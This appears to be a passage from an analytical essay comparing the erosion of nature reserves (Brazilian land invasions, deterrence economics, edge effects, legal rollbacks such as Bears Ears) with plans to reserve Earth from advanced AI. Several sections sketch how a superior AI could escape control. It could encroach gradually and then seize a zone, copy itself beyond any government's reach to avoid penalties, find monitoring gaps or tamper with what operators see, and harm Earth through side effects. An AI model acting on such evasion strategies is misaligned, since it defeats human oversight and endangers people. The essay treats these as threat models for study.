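In Jaci-Paraná the size of the occupation eventually became an argument against evicting the occupants. Rondônia no Ar reported that the assembly asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling against the 2021 law because of the eviction orders that prosecutors were seeking. Those orders called for people to leave immediately, and for their animals to be slaughtered and their houses, fences and corrals destroyed. The assembly's president said more than 1,500 families could lose their homes, which is a serious humanitarian objection that nobody could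 have raised when there were ten families.

The intruder in the invented example doesn't have to be human. Encroachment works whenever responding burdens the guard and the intruder can find out roughly how much it can take before the guard responds. The ranchers found this limit by trial over about twenty years. A superior optimizer could estimate it in advance and stay just below it. An AI that has agreed to stay off Earth might ask for one relay station, then machines to repair the station, then a mine to supply the parts. Each request could be reasonable, and refusing any one of them could mean a damaging dispute over very little.

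The pattern of gradual encroachment carries over to AI only in part, because an intruder has reason to go slowly only while the guard is strong enough to be worth avoiding. An AI would therefore be most likely to encroach on a reserved zone in small steps while humans could still respond. Once they no longer could, it could take the whole zone at once.

### Becker's deterrence model

Whether an intruder has anything to fear is the subject of a model that the economist Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker treated a would-be offender as someone comparing a gain with a risk. In its simplest form, with an intruder who cares only about the average outcome, the rule is that the intruder enters when

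b > p × f

where b is the gain from entering, p is the chance of capture and f is the penalty. Deterrence means making p × f, the expected penalty, larger than b.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the penalty is 1,000. An intruder with a 5 per cent chance of being caught faces an expected penalty of 50 and enters, while one with a 20 per cent chance faces 200 and stays out. The tipping point is the prize divided by the penalty (b/f), here 10 per cent. If a more skilful intruder can cut its chance of capture from 20 per cent to 2, its expected penalty falls to 20 and it enters, even though the guard is as vigilant as before.

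| Situation | p | f | p × f | Intruder with b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak patrols | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | Enters |
| Strong patrols | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | Stays out |
| Strong patrols, skilful intruder | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Enters |
| Same, and most of the penalty is unenforceable | 2% | 100 | 2 | Enters |

"Capture" is a slightly misleading word for p, which is the chance that an intruder actually pays the penalty, not just the chance of being seen. It equals the chance that somebody detects the offence, times the chance that a detected offender loses in court, times the chance that the state then collects. If these are 90, 30 and 20 per cent, p is only 5.4 per cent. Perfect detection would raise it to 6 per cent, which is still too low to deter anyone in the example.

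Jaci-Paraná looks much like this. The Independent reported fines and pending settlements of $280 million, or about $360,000 for each of the 778 identified invaders if split equally. But many of them never faced prosecution, and legal loopholes let most of the rest escape punishment.

The prospect of an amnesty weakens deterrence further. If the chance of an amnesty is *a*, and an amnesty cancels the penalty, the expected penalty becomes (1 − *a*) × p × f. With strong patrols, a one-in-two chance of amnesty lowers it from 200 to 100, which only equals the gain. If the amnesty also grants something valuable, such as a 30-year permit worth another 100, any chance above one in three makes intrusion worthwhile. Each amnesty also raises the next intruder's estimate of *a*. This is why Wellington Lamburgini of the Pastoral Land Commission, a Catholic charity, called the 2025 law a threat to every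 reserve that faces land invasions.

A large gap in capability lowers both p and f. It lowers p because a more capable intruder is better at hiding, forging papers, working through front men and picking moments when nobody is watching. It lowers f because a penalty can't exceed what the guard is able to impose. A court can fine a rancher because it can seize his truck, and jail him because the police are stronger than he is. If an AI keeps copies of itself on machines that no government controls, shutting down one data centre does it little harm. As the last row of the table shows, cutting p and f by a factor of ten each cuts the expected penalty by a factor of a hundred.

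The usual remedy for a low chance of capture (p) is to raise the penalty (f). Becker noted that this is attractive because a heavier fine costs the state very little, whereas more police cost a lot. With a 2 per cent chance of capture, a penalty above 5,000 would deter the skilful intruder. But this works only if the state can collect the penalty, so it fails against an intruder that the state can't punish.

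A common criticism of the model is that people don't reason this way. Some poachers are hungry or drunk, and many don't know the penalty. This criticism has less force for a superior optimizer, which would presumably estimate b, p and f better than any poacher. If staying out were the better choice, it would be easier to deter than a human, since it wouldn't enter by mistake. But staying out is unlikely to remain the better choice for long if the gap keeps growing.

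Instead of relying on deterrence, a guard can lower b in the inequality, as wardens do when they saw the horns off rhinos.

### Too few guards

A reserve with very few staff will have a low p. Coad and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread shortfalls in protected area resourcing undermine efforts to conserve biodiversity*, looked at management reports from more than 2,000 reserves. Fewer than a quarter reported having enough staff and money. The true share could well be lower, because most reserves have no assessment on file, and a park that can't pay its rangers is probably less likely to have completed one. But managers who complete assessments have an obvious reason to report that they need a bigger budget.

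In *Protected area personnel and ranger numbers are insufficient to deliver global expectations*, Appleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the world's reserves on land employ about 286,000 rangers, or one for every 72 square kilometres, and that the 30 per cent target would require roughly 1.5 million. At the current world average, a reserve the size of Jaci-Paraná would have 27 rangers. Because of nights, leave and office work, perhaps six of them would be in the forest at any moment, against hundreds of ranchers, some of them armed. Brasil de Fato described the inspections there as sporadic.

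More patrols seem to deter poaching, but the simplest evidence, the number of snares rangers find, is misleading. Rangers who walk twice as far may find twice as many snares even if poaching hasn't changed. If they find fewer, poachers may have given up or learned where the rangers walk. Researchers therefore prefer evidence that doesn't come from patrols.

*Effective Enforcement in a Conservation Area* (Hilborn et al., 2006) compared decades of patrol effort with animal counts in Tanzania's Serengeti. When money for enforcement collapsed in the late 1970s, poaching rose and the numbers of buffalo, elephants and rhinos fell steeply. Buffalo and elephants recovered after patrols resumed. The 1989 international ban on ivory may explain some of the recovery in elephants, but it can't explain the recovery in buffalo.

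A study of the Brazilian Amazon comes closer to an experiment. Since 2004, Brazil's space agency has run DETER, a satellite system that alerts the environment agency to new clearings soon after they appear. The satellites it used could not see through cloud. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) found that in places and years with more cloud, officials received fewer alerts and issued fewer fines, and more clearing followed the next year. Since people don't control cloud cover, this is good evidence that enforcement itself reduced deforestation, as long as the weather did not affect clearing in some other way that the analysis missed.

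Enforcement worked across the Amazon while it was failing badly in Jaci-Paraná, and the most likely explanation is speed. Agents who arrive within weeks can seize a chainsaw or burn a bulldozer, so the offender loses equipment whatever a court decides years later. Once the cattle are on the land and the case is in court, agents have missed the chance to impose that immediate loss.

### Fishing boats in marine reserves

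Marine reserves have no fences and usually no rangers, and until recently there was very little evidence about who enters them. In July 2025, two papers in the same issue of *Science* reported satellite evidence, and they seem to contradict each other. Seguin and colleagues, in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas*, found industrial fishing vessels in 47 per cent of the coastal reserves they studied. Raynor and colleagues, in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found almost none in fully and highly protected areas.

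Much of the difference comes from which reserves each study counted. Seguin and colleagues included coastal reserves of every kind. Many of those allow industrial fishing, so a trawler in one may harm the fish without encroaching. Raynor and colleagues counted only reserves that ban industrial fishing.

The two groups also reported different quantities. The 47 per cent is the share of reserves with at least some vessels over about three years, so it includes reserves with very few sightings. Raynor and colleagues reported density. When a satellite passed over, strict reserves held on average one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, and unprotected national waters held nine times that density. Vessels can therefore have visited a large share of reserves over three years even if the average reserve is nearly empty at any given moment.

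Detection accounts for some of the rest. Large fishing vessels often carry a transmitter, originally meant to prevent collisions, that makes them easy to track by broadcasting their identity and position, but a captain can switch it off. Radar satellites can detect metal hulls at night and through cloud by bouncing a signal off them, and a machine-learning model then sorts fishing vessels from other ships. Seguin and colleagues found that about two thirds of the fishing vessels that radar detected in reserves did not show up in the public tracking data. Studies that rely on transmitters alone will therefore miss most of the vessels, and probably the ones with the most to hide. Radar also misses small boats and any vessel that isn't there when the satellite passes, and a ship it detects inside a reserve may just be crossing it.

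Raynor's result is encouraging because it suggests that a clear ban can keep industrial fleets out of waters too expensive to patrol by ship. But the ninefold difference is a raw comparison, like those that produced misleading results in early studies of forests. Many of the largest strict reserves are in remote waters with little to catch, so the ban is probably not the only reason fleets stay away.

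### AI on the side of the guards

One objection is that AI would also help the guards, as it already does. The vessel detection in both *Science* papers depends on machine learning, and no team of people could look through that many radar images. In a few parks, rangers plan patrols with models that predict where poachers will set snares, and trail cameras can detect a person and send an alert within minutes.

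Satellites can also make responses cheaper, which directly addresses the problem of small steps. Smith (2025), in a presentation from Brazil's environment agency, described embargoes that officials impose without visiting the site. Officials compare satellite maps of recent clearing with clearing permits and earlier embargoes. Where the clearing was illegal, they forbid use of the cleared land, except for subsistence, and publish its exact location. These embargoes need no helicopter or armed escort. In the invented example, if a response cost 5 instead of 50, the guard would have a reason to act against the first clearing, which did 10 units of damage.

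Publishing the location also allows slaughterhouses to refuse cattle from embargoed land, which makes encroachment less profitable as well as raising the penalty. JBS, the world's largest meatpacker, stated in court filings that its monitoring system had blocked more than 20,000 farms in Rondônia. But evading even this well-funded buyer took little skill. According to the same filings, a rancher sold JBS 73 animals from Jaci-Paraná by giving coordinates outside the reserve.

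The objection is right about detection, and cheap detection does sometimes make enforcement cheap too. It is weaker on the remaining steps. The Jaci-Paraná reserve had satellite images, a cattle census, the names of 778 invaders and dozens of court rulings, and it still lost most of its forest. Better image recognition would have helped little, because nobody was both willing and able to make the ranchers leave.

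AI could help with some of that too, by drafting lawsuits, tracing front men and checking papers for fraud. But the intruder's lawyers and forgers can use the same tools. If both sides improve equally, p may stay about the same. The guards gain only if their AI is better or they control more of the computers that run AI.

An advanced AI would by definition be more capable than the guards of a region reserved from it, so they could keep up only by relying on another AI of about the same strength. That AI would then need its own reason to stay out of the region. Intrusions would also be harder to detect than illegal fishing. A trawler can switch off its transmitter, but its hull still reflects radar. An AI that understood the monitoring system better than its operators could look for gaps in coverage, or get into the system and alter what the operators see.

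## Edge effects: harm that crosses a boundary nobody breaks

A park can lose its animals even if nobody enters it illegally. Until 2020, people could legally trap wolverines on unprotected land around the national parks of the Canadian Rockies. *Protection status, human disturbance, snow cover and trapping drive density* (2022) put the average harvest rate at 13 per cent or more a year, about three times the recommended rate. So few wolverines lived outside the parks that many of the trapped animals had probably come from inside, and numbers fell inside the parks too. Wolves in the same area were 6.7 times as likely to die when they travelled outside the parks.

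An edge effect is a change inside a boundary caused by what happens outside it, and it is strongest near the edge. The core of a reserve is the part too far from the boundary for edge effects to reach. A buffer is a zone around the core where the rules allow some uses, such as grazing, but ban the most damaging ones.

Edge effects differ from encroachment because the party that causes them may obey every rule. The trappers committed no offence, so rangers had nothing to detect and there was no penalty to raise. Becker's model of deterrence therefore does not apply to edge effects. To stop this kind of harm, a guard needs some authority over land outside the reserve.

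### How much of a reserve is core

Suppose that edge effects reach a depth d into a square reserve with sides of length L. The core is a smaller square inside it. Each of its sides is shorter by d at both ends, so it has length L − 2d, and the core's share of the whole area is

(1 − 2d/L)²

A reserve 10 kilometres across keeps 64 per cent of its area as core if edge effects reach 1 kilometre inside the boundary, 16 per cent if they reach 3 kilometres, and none if they reach 5 kilometres.

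| Side of square | d = 100 m | d = 300 m | d = 1 km | d = 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 64% | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 km | 96% | 88% | 64% | 16% |
| 100 km | 99.6% | 98.8% | 96% | 88% |

Many reserves belong in the top row. According to WCS (2008), a conservation organization, half of the land reserves in the global database in 2007 were smaller than 98 hectares, roughly a square 1 kilometre across. Only 5 per cent were larger than 14,000 hectares, or about 12 kilometres across. But those few large reserves hold most of the protected land, so a typical hectare of it is less exposed to edge effects than the size of a typical reserve suggests.

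The amount of core in a reserve depends on its shape as well as its size. If edge effects reach 1 kilometre inward, a circular reserve of 100 square kilometres has 68 per cent of its area as core, slightly more than a square does. Four separate squares with the same total area have 36 per cent. A strip 2 kilometres wide and 50 long has no core, because every point in it is within a kilometre of an edge. A road through the middle of a reserve also reduces the core, because it adds two edges.

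For a spherical region of radius R, such as a volume of space around a planet, the core's share is (1 − d/R)³. If d is a tenth of R, the core is 73 per cent of the sphere's volume, compared with 81 per cent of a circle's area. If the aim is to protect one planet at the centre, the share hardly matters, because the planet is in the core as long as R is larger than d.

### Measuring the depth

The best evidence for the value of d in these formulas comes from an experiment that began north of Manaus, Brazil, in 1979. *An Amazonian rainforest and its fragments as a laboratory of global change* (Laurance, Camargo and colleagues, 2018) summarizes its first 38 years. Clearing on three cattle ranches left 11 square patches of rainforest, each of 1, 10 or 100 hectares. Researchers had counted many of the plants and animals before the clearing, so they could compare each patch with its own past as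 well as with intact forest nearby.

Pasture is hotter and drier than rainforest, and once people clear the land beside a patch of forest, wind, light and dry air come in from the side. Trees near the edge dry out or blow down, and vines and fast-growing trees take their place. The air above a large clearing also heats up and rises, which pulls in damp air from under the trees. Much of that moisture then falls as rain on the clearing instead of the forest.

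Edge depth depends on the effect. In the experiment, effects reached between 10 and 300 metres into the forest. In parts of the Amazon where fires spread in from pasture, the depth was at least 2 to 3 kilometres. By the table above, a reserve 10 kilometres across could be nearly all core for wind but mostly edge for fire. Effects from several edges also add up, so a corner is more affected than the middle of a side.

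Within a few years, vines and side branches grow across the gap at a forest edge and "seal" it, which keeps out some of the heat and wind. The ranchers also abandoned much of their pasture, and young forest grew up around the patches and let animals return. This regrowth and the near absence of hunting, logging and fire make the experiment a mild case. Even so, Laurance and colleagues recommend that Amazon reserves cover thousands to tens of thousands of square kilometres. They cite an estimate that a patch of 100 square kilometres would lose a substantial part of its bird species within a century if birds could not cross the land around it.

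### Lions at the border and boats on the line

Sometimes animals die because they leave a reserve, even though nothing harmful enters it. Woodroffe and Ginsberg (1998), in *Edge effects and the extinction of populations inside protected areas*, studied large carnivores such as lions and wolves. Conflict with people at reserve borders killed more of these animals than anything else, and the species most likely to vanish from small reserves were those that range widely, however numerous they were. Population size was a poor predictor of which ones disappeared, although in theory small populations should die out first because chance events can wipe them out.

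Woodroffe and Ginsberg call the border areas population sinks, where more animals die than are born and only newcomers keep up the numbers. A sink can also reduce the population in the core. *Anthropogenic edge effects and aging errors by hunters can affect the sustainability* (2023) models this for lion hunting around Hwange in Zimbabwe. In the model, hunters and herders kill lions only in the edge zone, but young lions looking for a territory move to wherever lions are scarcest, which is often the edge. How far the effect reaches into the core therefore depends on how far the animals travel as well as on the range of the hunters' guns.

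Some of the killing at borders is illegal, so this evidence mixes edge effects with poaching. Fishing along the edge of marine reserves, which fishers call "fishing the line", is a clearer example. Fish multiply inside a closed area and some swim out, so boats fish just outside, where the catch is best. Murawski, Wigley and colleagues (2005), in *Effort distribution and catches adjacent to temperate MPAs*, found that about 10 per cent of trawling for bottom-dwelling fish off New England took place within 1 kilometre of the closed areas, and about a quarter within 5 kilometres.

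Boats fishing just outside a marine reserve catch fish that would otherwise have gone back in. Ohayon, Granot and Belmaker (2021), in *A meta-analysis reveals edge effects within marine protected areas*, combined data from 27 reserves that ban fishing and found that fish populations were 60 per cent smaller at the border than in the core. The reduction reached about a kilometre inside. Reserves with a buffer around them showed no such effect. Buffers seem to help lions for a similar reason. *Factors influencing lion movements and habitat use in the western Serengeti ecosystem* (2022) explains that a buffer, even one that allows hunting and grazing, gives carnivores room to keep away from crowded edges.

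Fishing the line also fits the argument from erosion better than farm fertilizer in a wetland does. The trawler's captain gains a great deal from the reserve by lawfully catching fish that leave it. A superior optimizer could likewise take anything valuable that leaves a reserved zone.

### When the surroundings change

*Averting biodiversity collapse in tropical forest protected areas* (Laurance, Useche and colleagues, 2012) is the widest survey of what happens around reserves, covering 60 tropical forest reserves in 36 countries. The team interviewed 262 researchers, who had worked at their reserves for 19 years on average, and asked how 31 groups of plants and animals had changed over two to three decades. It also asked about 21 possible causes, such as logging, fire and roads, both inside each reserve and in a band 3 kilometres wide around it.

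Half of the reserves had suffered fairly serious declines. In the band surrounding them, 85 per cent had lost forest and only 2 per cent had gained any. Forest loss, more fires and more logging outside the reserves were three of the most important predictors of poor health inside. For 19 of the 21 causes, conditions inside also tended to follow conditions outside. *Border Buffers* (Laurance, 2013) compares reserves to mirrors that reflect the health of their surroundings.

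These data are people's recollections, scored as up, down or stable. They are fairly reliable, since 86 per cent of 59 independent datasets agreed with them and none showed the opposite trend. But they don't establish that the changes outside caused the changes inside. The match was closest for temperature and rainfall, where the same weather affects both areas. Hunting may match because the same people hunt on both sides of the line, which would be encroachment. Air and water pollution had weaker or less direct effects than logging and hunting. The survey therefore supports wide buffers, but it is not evidence that by-products drifting in from outside were the main threat to these forests.

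Climate change acts like an edge effect that reaches every part of every reserve, including the core. The Manaus researchers had expected their plots in intact forest to stay roughly the same, as a baseline for the patches. Instead, trees there began to grow and die faster, and vines became more common. The cause is uncertain, but the leading candidate is the extra carbon dioxide in the air.

A reserve's climate can also shift outside its borders. Loarie, Duffy and colleagues (2009), in *The velocity of climate change*, calculated that a species would have to move an average of 0.42 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature. At the local speeds they estimated, only 8 per cent of reserves would keep their present climate somewhere within their borders for more than a century.

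The Great Barrier Reef is an unusually good test because it has well-enforced zones with different rules. Hughes, Kerry and colleagues (2017), in *Global warming and recurrent mass bleaching of corals*, found that protection from fishing made almost no difference to how badly corals bleached in the heat of 2016. In August 2025 the Australian Institute of Marine Science reported that two of the reef's three regions had had their largest annual fall in coral cover since its monitoring began, mainly because of the heat in 2024. The park authority could not have prevented this by changing the boundary or the patrols.

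### What Earth needs from outside

Earth as a whole is better sealed than any park, but some things still have to arrive and others have to leave.

| What Earth needs | What outside industry could do to it |
|---|---|
| Sunlight arriving | Block it with solar collectors or dust |
| Waste heat leaving | Add more heat, or surround Earth with warm structures |
| A stable orbit | Remove mass from the Sun or send asteroids onto new paths |
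| A clean atmosphere | Pollute it with exhaust, smoke or falling debris |

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares gives the best-known example. An AI that wants as much energy as possible might enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors. Earth would freeze, even though the AI never touched it.

An enclosure that was far from complete would still do serious damage. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a small percentage change in the energy it absorbs changes its absolute temperature by about a quarter of that percentage. Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so losing 10 per cent of its sunlight would cool it by about 6.6 degrees, somewhat more than the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. Spreading ice would reflect more light and cool the planet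 further.

Replying to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialization on Earth would wreck the climate first. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat alone could be a problem, because computing turns energy into heat. It describes the heat as strictly proportional to the amount and speed of computation, which is true only at a fixed efficiency, and chips have become far more efficient over the decades. But nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which eventually has to leave the planet.

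At present this heat is negligible on a global scale. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. *The industrial explosion*, a forum post, argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before fully robotic factories take over. If energy use grew in proportion, one tenfold increase would warm Earth by about a tenth of a degree. A second would bring the total to about 1 degree, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

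The heat added to the planet depends largely on the source of the energy. Fusion plants, or satellites that beam power down, would add all of their heat. Solar panels on the ground add much less because they mostly redirect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, although dark panels on pale desert do absorb extra. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites a design by Damon Binder for a simple solar power system that abundant robot workers could double in weeks. At that speed, the land the panels cover might become a problem before their heat does.

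Earth's orbit is harder to disturb. If an AI slowly removed 1 per cent of the Sun's mass, the orbit would widen by about 1 per cent. That mass is more than 3,000 Earths, so this is a problem for the distant future. But stray asteroids and debris could come much earlier.

### Where would the boundary have to be?

The Earth-Cosmos Binary reserves Earth and its "surrounding vicinity", which Baum and Owe suggest could include the Solar System or even the Milky Way. They acknowledge that this might limit astronomy and space missions, but expect that life on Earth could otherwise go on much as it does now. Whether that is true depends heavily on where the boundary is.

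If the vicinity ended just beyond the Moon, the Sun would be outside it, and the AI could enclose the Sun without breaking the rule. Baum and Owe expect optimization to start close to the boundary, so the AI might do this early.

Including the Sun is necessary, but it may not be enough. Suppose the boundary is a sphere around the Sun at twice Earth's distance from it. The AI may take any sunlight that passes the boundary, so it builds a complete shell of collectors just outside. Earth still gets all its sunlight. But the collectors warm up, and if their inner side is as warm as their outer side, they shine infrared light back into the zone. By a rough calculation, every square metre of Earth would receive about 340 watts from the shell on average, as much as now arrives from the Sun. The oceans would eventually boil away.

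This heat falls with the square of the shell's distance. A shell at the distance of Neptune, 15 times farther out, would add about 1.5 watts per square metre, roughly half the warming influence that human activity has had so far. For this one effect, the edge depth extends beyond the orbits of all the planets. A boundary well beyond Neptune would make the heat harmless, and one around the whole Milky Way would make it negligible. The compromise between preserving Earth and optimizing the cosmos still works, because even a generously defined Solar System is a tiny part of a galaxy, but the "vicinity" has to be much larger than the space people use.

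*AI 2040* has the opposite layout, with industry on Earth and preserves around it on 99 per cent of the world. Suppose the industrial zones take up the remaining 1 per cent of land, and their smoke or dust causes harm up to 100 kilometres away. If the zones are squares 100 kilometres across, there are about 150 of them, and the band of harm covers roughly 8 per cent of the land, which leaves most of the preserves as core. If they are squares 10 kilometres across and evenly spread, there are about 15,000, and almost no land is out of reach. Planners should therefore prefer a few large zones, just as ecologists advise a few large reserves.

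The scenario's remedy is to move most industry into space to protect Earth's environment. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* calls this a bit optimistic, because people on Earth still need things made for them and the move takes a lot of work. Every launch also passes through air that the preserves share. Plan A therefore needs limits on what may leave the industrial zones, as well as a map of them.

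### Does the edge deepen as the intruder gets stronger?

When the United States created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, people saw hunters, loggers and settlers as the threats, and a boundary a few kilometres farther out would have helped against all of them. Industry has since changed the climate inside every park. A more powerful actor usually uses more energy and material, so it produces more by-products that travel farther. It also produces new kinds of by-product, which are hard to plan for because nobody can draw a boundary to allow for an effect they haven't thought of.

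Rapid growth makes this harm worse. The forest edges near Manaus sealed because the disturbance eased and plants had several years to grow. An economy that doubles within weeks would give neither ecosystems nor regulators that time. An AI may also miss the warning signs. A factory owner who pollutes the air has to breathe some of it, but an AI doesn't need oxygen, farmland or drinking water, so it could ruin all three without noticing any loss of its own.

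A good reply is that a more capable agent is also better at controlling its spillovers. The AI with the shell of collectors could insulate the inner side and radiate its heat outwards, or leave a gap for the planet it had enclosed. Humans have done something similar on a smaller scale. Chemical makers damaged the ozone layer without knowing it, and after governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industry replaced nearly all the chemicals responsible. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

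The reply is right about what the AI could do, but the AI would also need a reason to do it. An AI that wants people on Earth to do well would treat its waste heat as a problem to solve, but one committed only to staying outside a line would not, and it is hard to word an instruction that covers side effects. Even an AI with some concern for Earth might put off the insulation until after a fight with other powerful AIs, because, as Christiano points out, being a few days faster in such a fight can win one of them a much larger share of everything.

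## Legal rollback: when the rule itself is changed

A government that can create a reserve can usually weaken it too. Legal rollback takes three forms. Downgrading loosens the rules, downsizing reduces the area, and degazettement abolishes the reserve. Conservation researchers Michael Mascia and Sharon Pailler introduced these terms in 2011, and the standard abbreviation for them is PADDD.

The US Congress downgraded Yosemite in 1892 by authorizing wagon roads there, and downsized it in 1905 by removing 30 per cent of the park for forestry and mining. The 2014 abolition of Jaci-Paraná was a degazettement, and the 2025 amnesty for its ranchers was a downgrade.

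PADDDtracker, a database of these events, records a rollback once a government has signed it into law, even if no mine has opened yet. It does not record a rise in illegal logging or a collapse in patrols, because neither changes the law. The database therefore measures how durable the rules are, but not how well they are enforced.

### How researchers built the record

Mascia and Pailler searched published studies and news reports and found 89 cases in 27 countries. For *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) searched legal archives in the United States and the nine Amazonian countries, consulted experts, and added records from 66 other countries, some from volunteers. They found 3,749 events in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018: 2,705 downgrades, 698 downsizes and 346 degazettements. Governments ended protection on about 520,000 square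 kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million.

Of the 3,015 events with a known cause, 62 per cent made way for industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mines, dams, roads and commercial farms. Another 28 per cent involved villages, small-scale farming, or land rights that governments returned to local people.

There are more events than decisions, because one legal change can affect several reserves at once. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that 89 per cent of events came from such changes. In the United States, a single regulation in 2016 produced 186 of the country's 269 events. It allowed Native American tribes to gather plants for traditional uses in national parks if this did no significant ecological harm. Only 34 of the 269 events were for industry. But President Trump's cuts to two monuments in 2017 account for more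 than half of all the land that the US government had removed from protection since 1892.

The global database also misses many events. *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025) found 73 downsizes in Myanmar between 1989 and 2020, where the database listed one event. Pidaung Wildlife Sanctuary, founded in 1927, had lost 83 per cent of its area. A newer version of the database holds 4,962 events in 78 countries up to 2021, but some of the increase may reflect better searching. Better searching may also partly explain why 78 per cent of the events in the 2019 count happened after 1999, though there were also more reserves to weaken by then.

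A strict definition of rollback can make a permissive country appear to protect its reserves well. Bolivia allows oil and mining in some parks from the day it creates them, so a drilling permit there changes no rule and does not count as a rollback. Only 5 per cent of the country's reserves are recorded as affected.

Reserves can also lapse without any legal change. The University of Kent's press release *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* describes a 2025 paper in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that calls this "conservation abandonment". Governments or charities stop funding a project, dismantle it or let it lapse, often without telling anyone, and continue to count it as a success. The release also reports that legal rollbacks have "stripped protections" from an area the size of Greenland. That overstates the loss, because governments loosened the rules but kept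 the reserve on roughly three quarters of that area.

### Which reserves lose protection

Large tropical reserves close to towns and cities are the most likely to lose protection, according to research that Golden Kroner and colleagues cite. In Brazil, reserves that had already lost more forest were more likely to shrink or disappear, because politicians preferred to bargain away failing ones. Encroachment can therefore lead to rollback, since ranchers who clear enough of a reserve weaken the case for keeping it.

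The share of reserves affected varies widely between countries. Golden Kroner and colleagues found no affected reserves in Suriname or Guyana, but 20 per cent of land reserves were affected in Australia, 43 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 85 per cent in Colombia. Colombia's figure is high because changes to national laws opened many parks at once. The country later reversed many of those changes.

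Worldwide, governments reversed 24 per cent of rollbacks and offset 5 per cent by protecting land somewhere else. In Amazonia they reversed 67 per cent, which implies that they reversed only about 18 per cent in the rest of the world. Reversing a rollback may not restore the habitat. In peninsular Malaysia and Peru, forest loss sped up after governments downsized or abolished reserves. The forests that Congress removed from Yosemite are more fragmented today than those that stayed in the park or later returned to it.

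One successful proposal may also be enough to roll back a reserve's protection, however many its defenders have already defeated. In 2017 Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, after 114 failed proposals over 30 years. If each proposal had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, there would be a 69 per cent chance that at least one of 115 would pass.

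### Bears Ears and the Atlantic canyons

Two American national monuments have changed status with almost every change of president since 2016. Presidents create national monuments under the Antiquities Act of 1906 without a vote in Congress.

| Year | Bears Ears, Utah | Northeast Canyons and Seamounts, Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Obama creates it | Obama creates it and bans commercial fishing |
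| 2017 | Trump cuts it by 85% | No change |
| 2020 | No change | Trump lifts the ban |
| 2021 | Biden restores it | Biden reimposes the ban |
| 2026 | Trump cuts it by 91% | Trump lifts the ban |

Bears Ears contains canyons, cliff dwellings and burial sites, and it was the first monument a president created at the request of Native American tribes. Its original area was 1.35 million acres, or about 5,500 square kilometres. The cut of July 2026 left about 121,000 acres, according to KSL's *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*. The White House argued that earlier presidents had abused the Antiquities Act, and that the smaller monument would allow mining of uranium, copper and other minerals.

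Restoring the monument in 2021 did not undo all the effects of the first cut. In a complaint, NRDC (2026), an environmental organization, and nine other groups state that companies staked mining claims on the excluded land after 2017, and did so again after the 2026 cut. Under American law, a valid claim generally survives later protection of the land. Each cut can therefore leave mining claims in place, even if the next president restores the old boundary exactly.

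NRDC argues that the Antiquities Act lets presidents create monuments and that only Congress may shrink them. The tribes and environmental groups that sued in 2017 never got a ruling on this, because the court paused their cases when Biden restored the monument. Judge Tanya Chutkan reopened the cases in October 2026 and ordered the government to give 48 hours' notice before anyone disturbs the ground on the excluded land. *Tribes sue Trump administration, alleging harm to Bears Ears* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026) reported two more lawsuits from tribal nations in November.

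Utah has its own lawsuit against Biden's restoration. A lower court dismissed it, but an appeals court revived it in June (Winslow, 2026, *Court revives lawsuit challenging decision to expand Utah national monuments*). Nine years after the first cut, the most important legal question is still open, and companies can stake claims on the land in the meantime.

The Atlantic reserve covers 4,913 square miles (about 12,700 square kilometres) at the edge of the continental shelf east of Cape Cod. President Trump lifted its fishing ban on 6 February 2026, and NOAA Fisheries' *Final Rule to Conform U.S. Fishery Regulations With the Presidential Proclamation* (2026) changed the fishing regulations to match, effective 3 April. Some limits on gear remain. The agency said it was acting on input from fishing companies and wanted to improve economic conditions for fishermen, according to The Maritime Executive's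 *NOAA Reopens Northeast Canyons Nat'l Monument to Commercial Fishing*. The reserve's name and boundary haven't changed, so a map of protected areas wouldn't show that the ban was lifted.

The government had more trouble in the Pacific. In April 2025 Trump ordered a much larger reserve southwest of Hawaii, now called Pacific Islands Heritage, reopened to fishing. The fisheries service then wrote to permit holders that they could fish there, and the environmental law group Earthjustice said boats returned within days, Newsday reported. That August, a judge blocked the change because the agency had skipped the public comment the law requires, according to Cusick (2025) in *Judge blocks Trump bid to allow fishing at marine monument*.

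The win on procedure protected the reserve for 15 months. On 9 November 2026 the agency proposed the change again, this time with a 30-day comment period. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Reignites Commercial Fishing Proposal for Pacific Marine Monument* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that won in 2025, notes that the agency does not expect boats to catch more fish. It expects at most a "minor, beneficial impact" from shorter trips and lower fuel costs. If so, an intruder may seek a rollback even when it has little to gain, because asking takes little effort and the people who grant the request don't bear the loss.

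### The arithmetic of permanence

The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* wants humanity to reserve Earth or the Solar System forever. To see how demanding that is, suppose a reserve has the same chance *h* of abolition every year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − h)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of abolition | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically nil |
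| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

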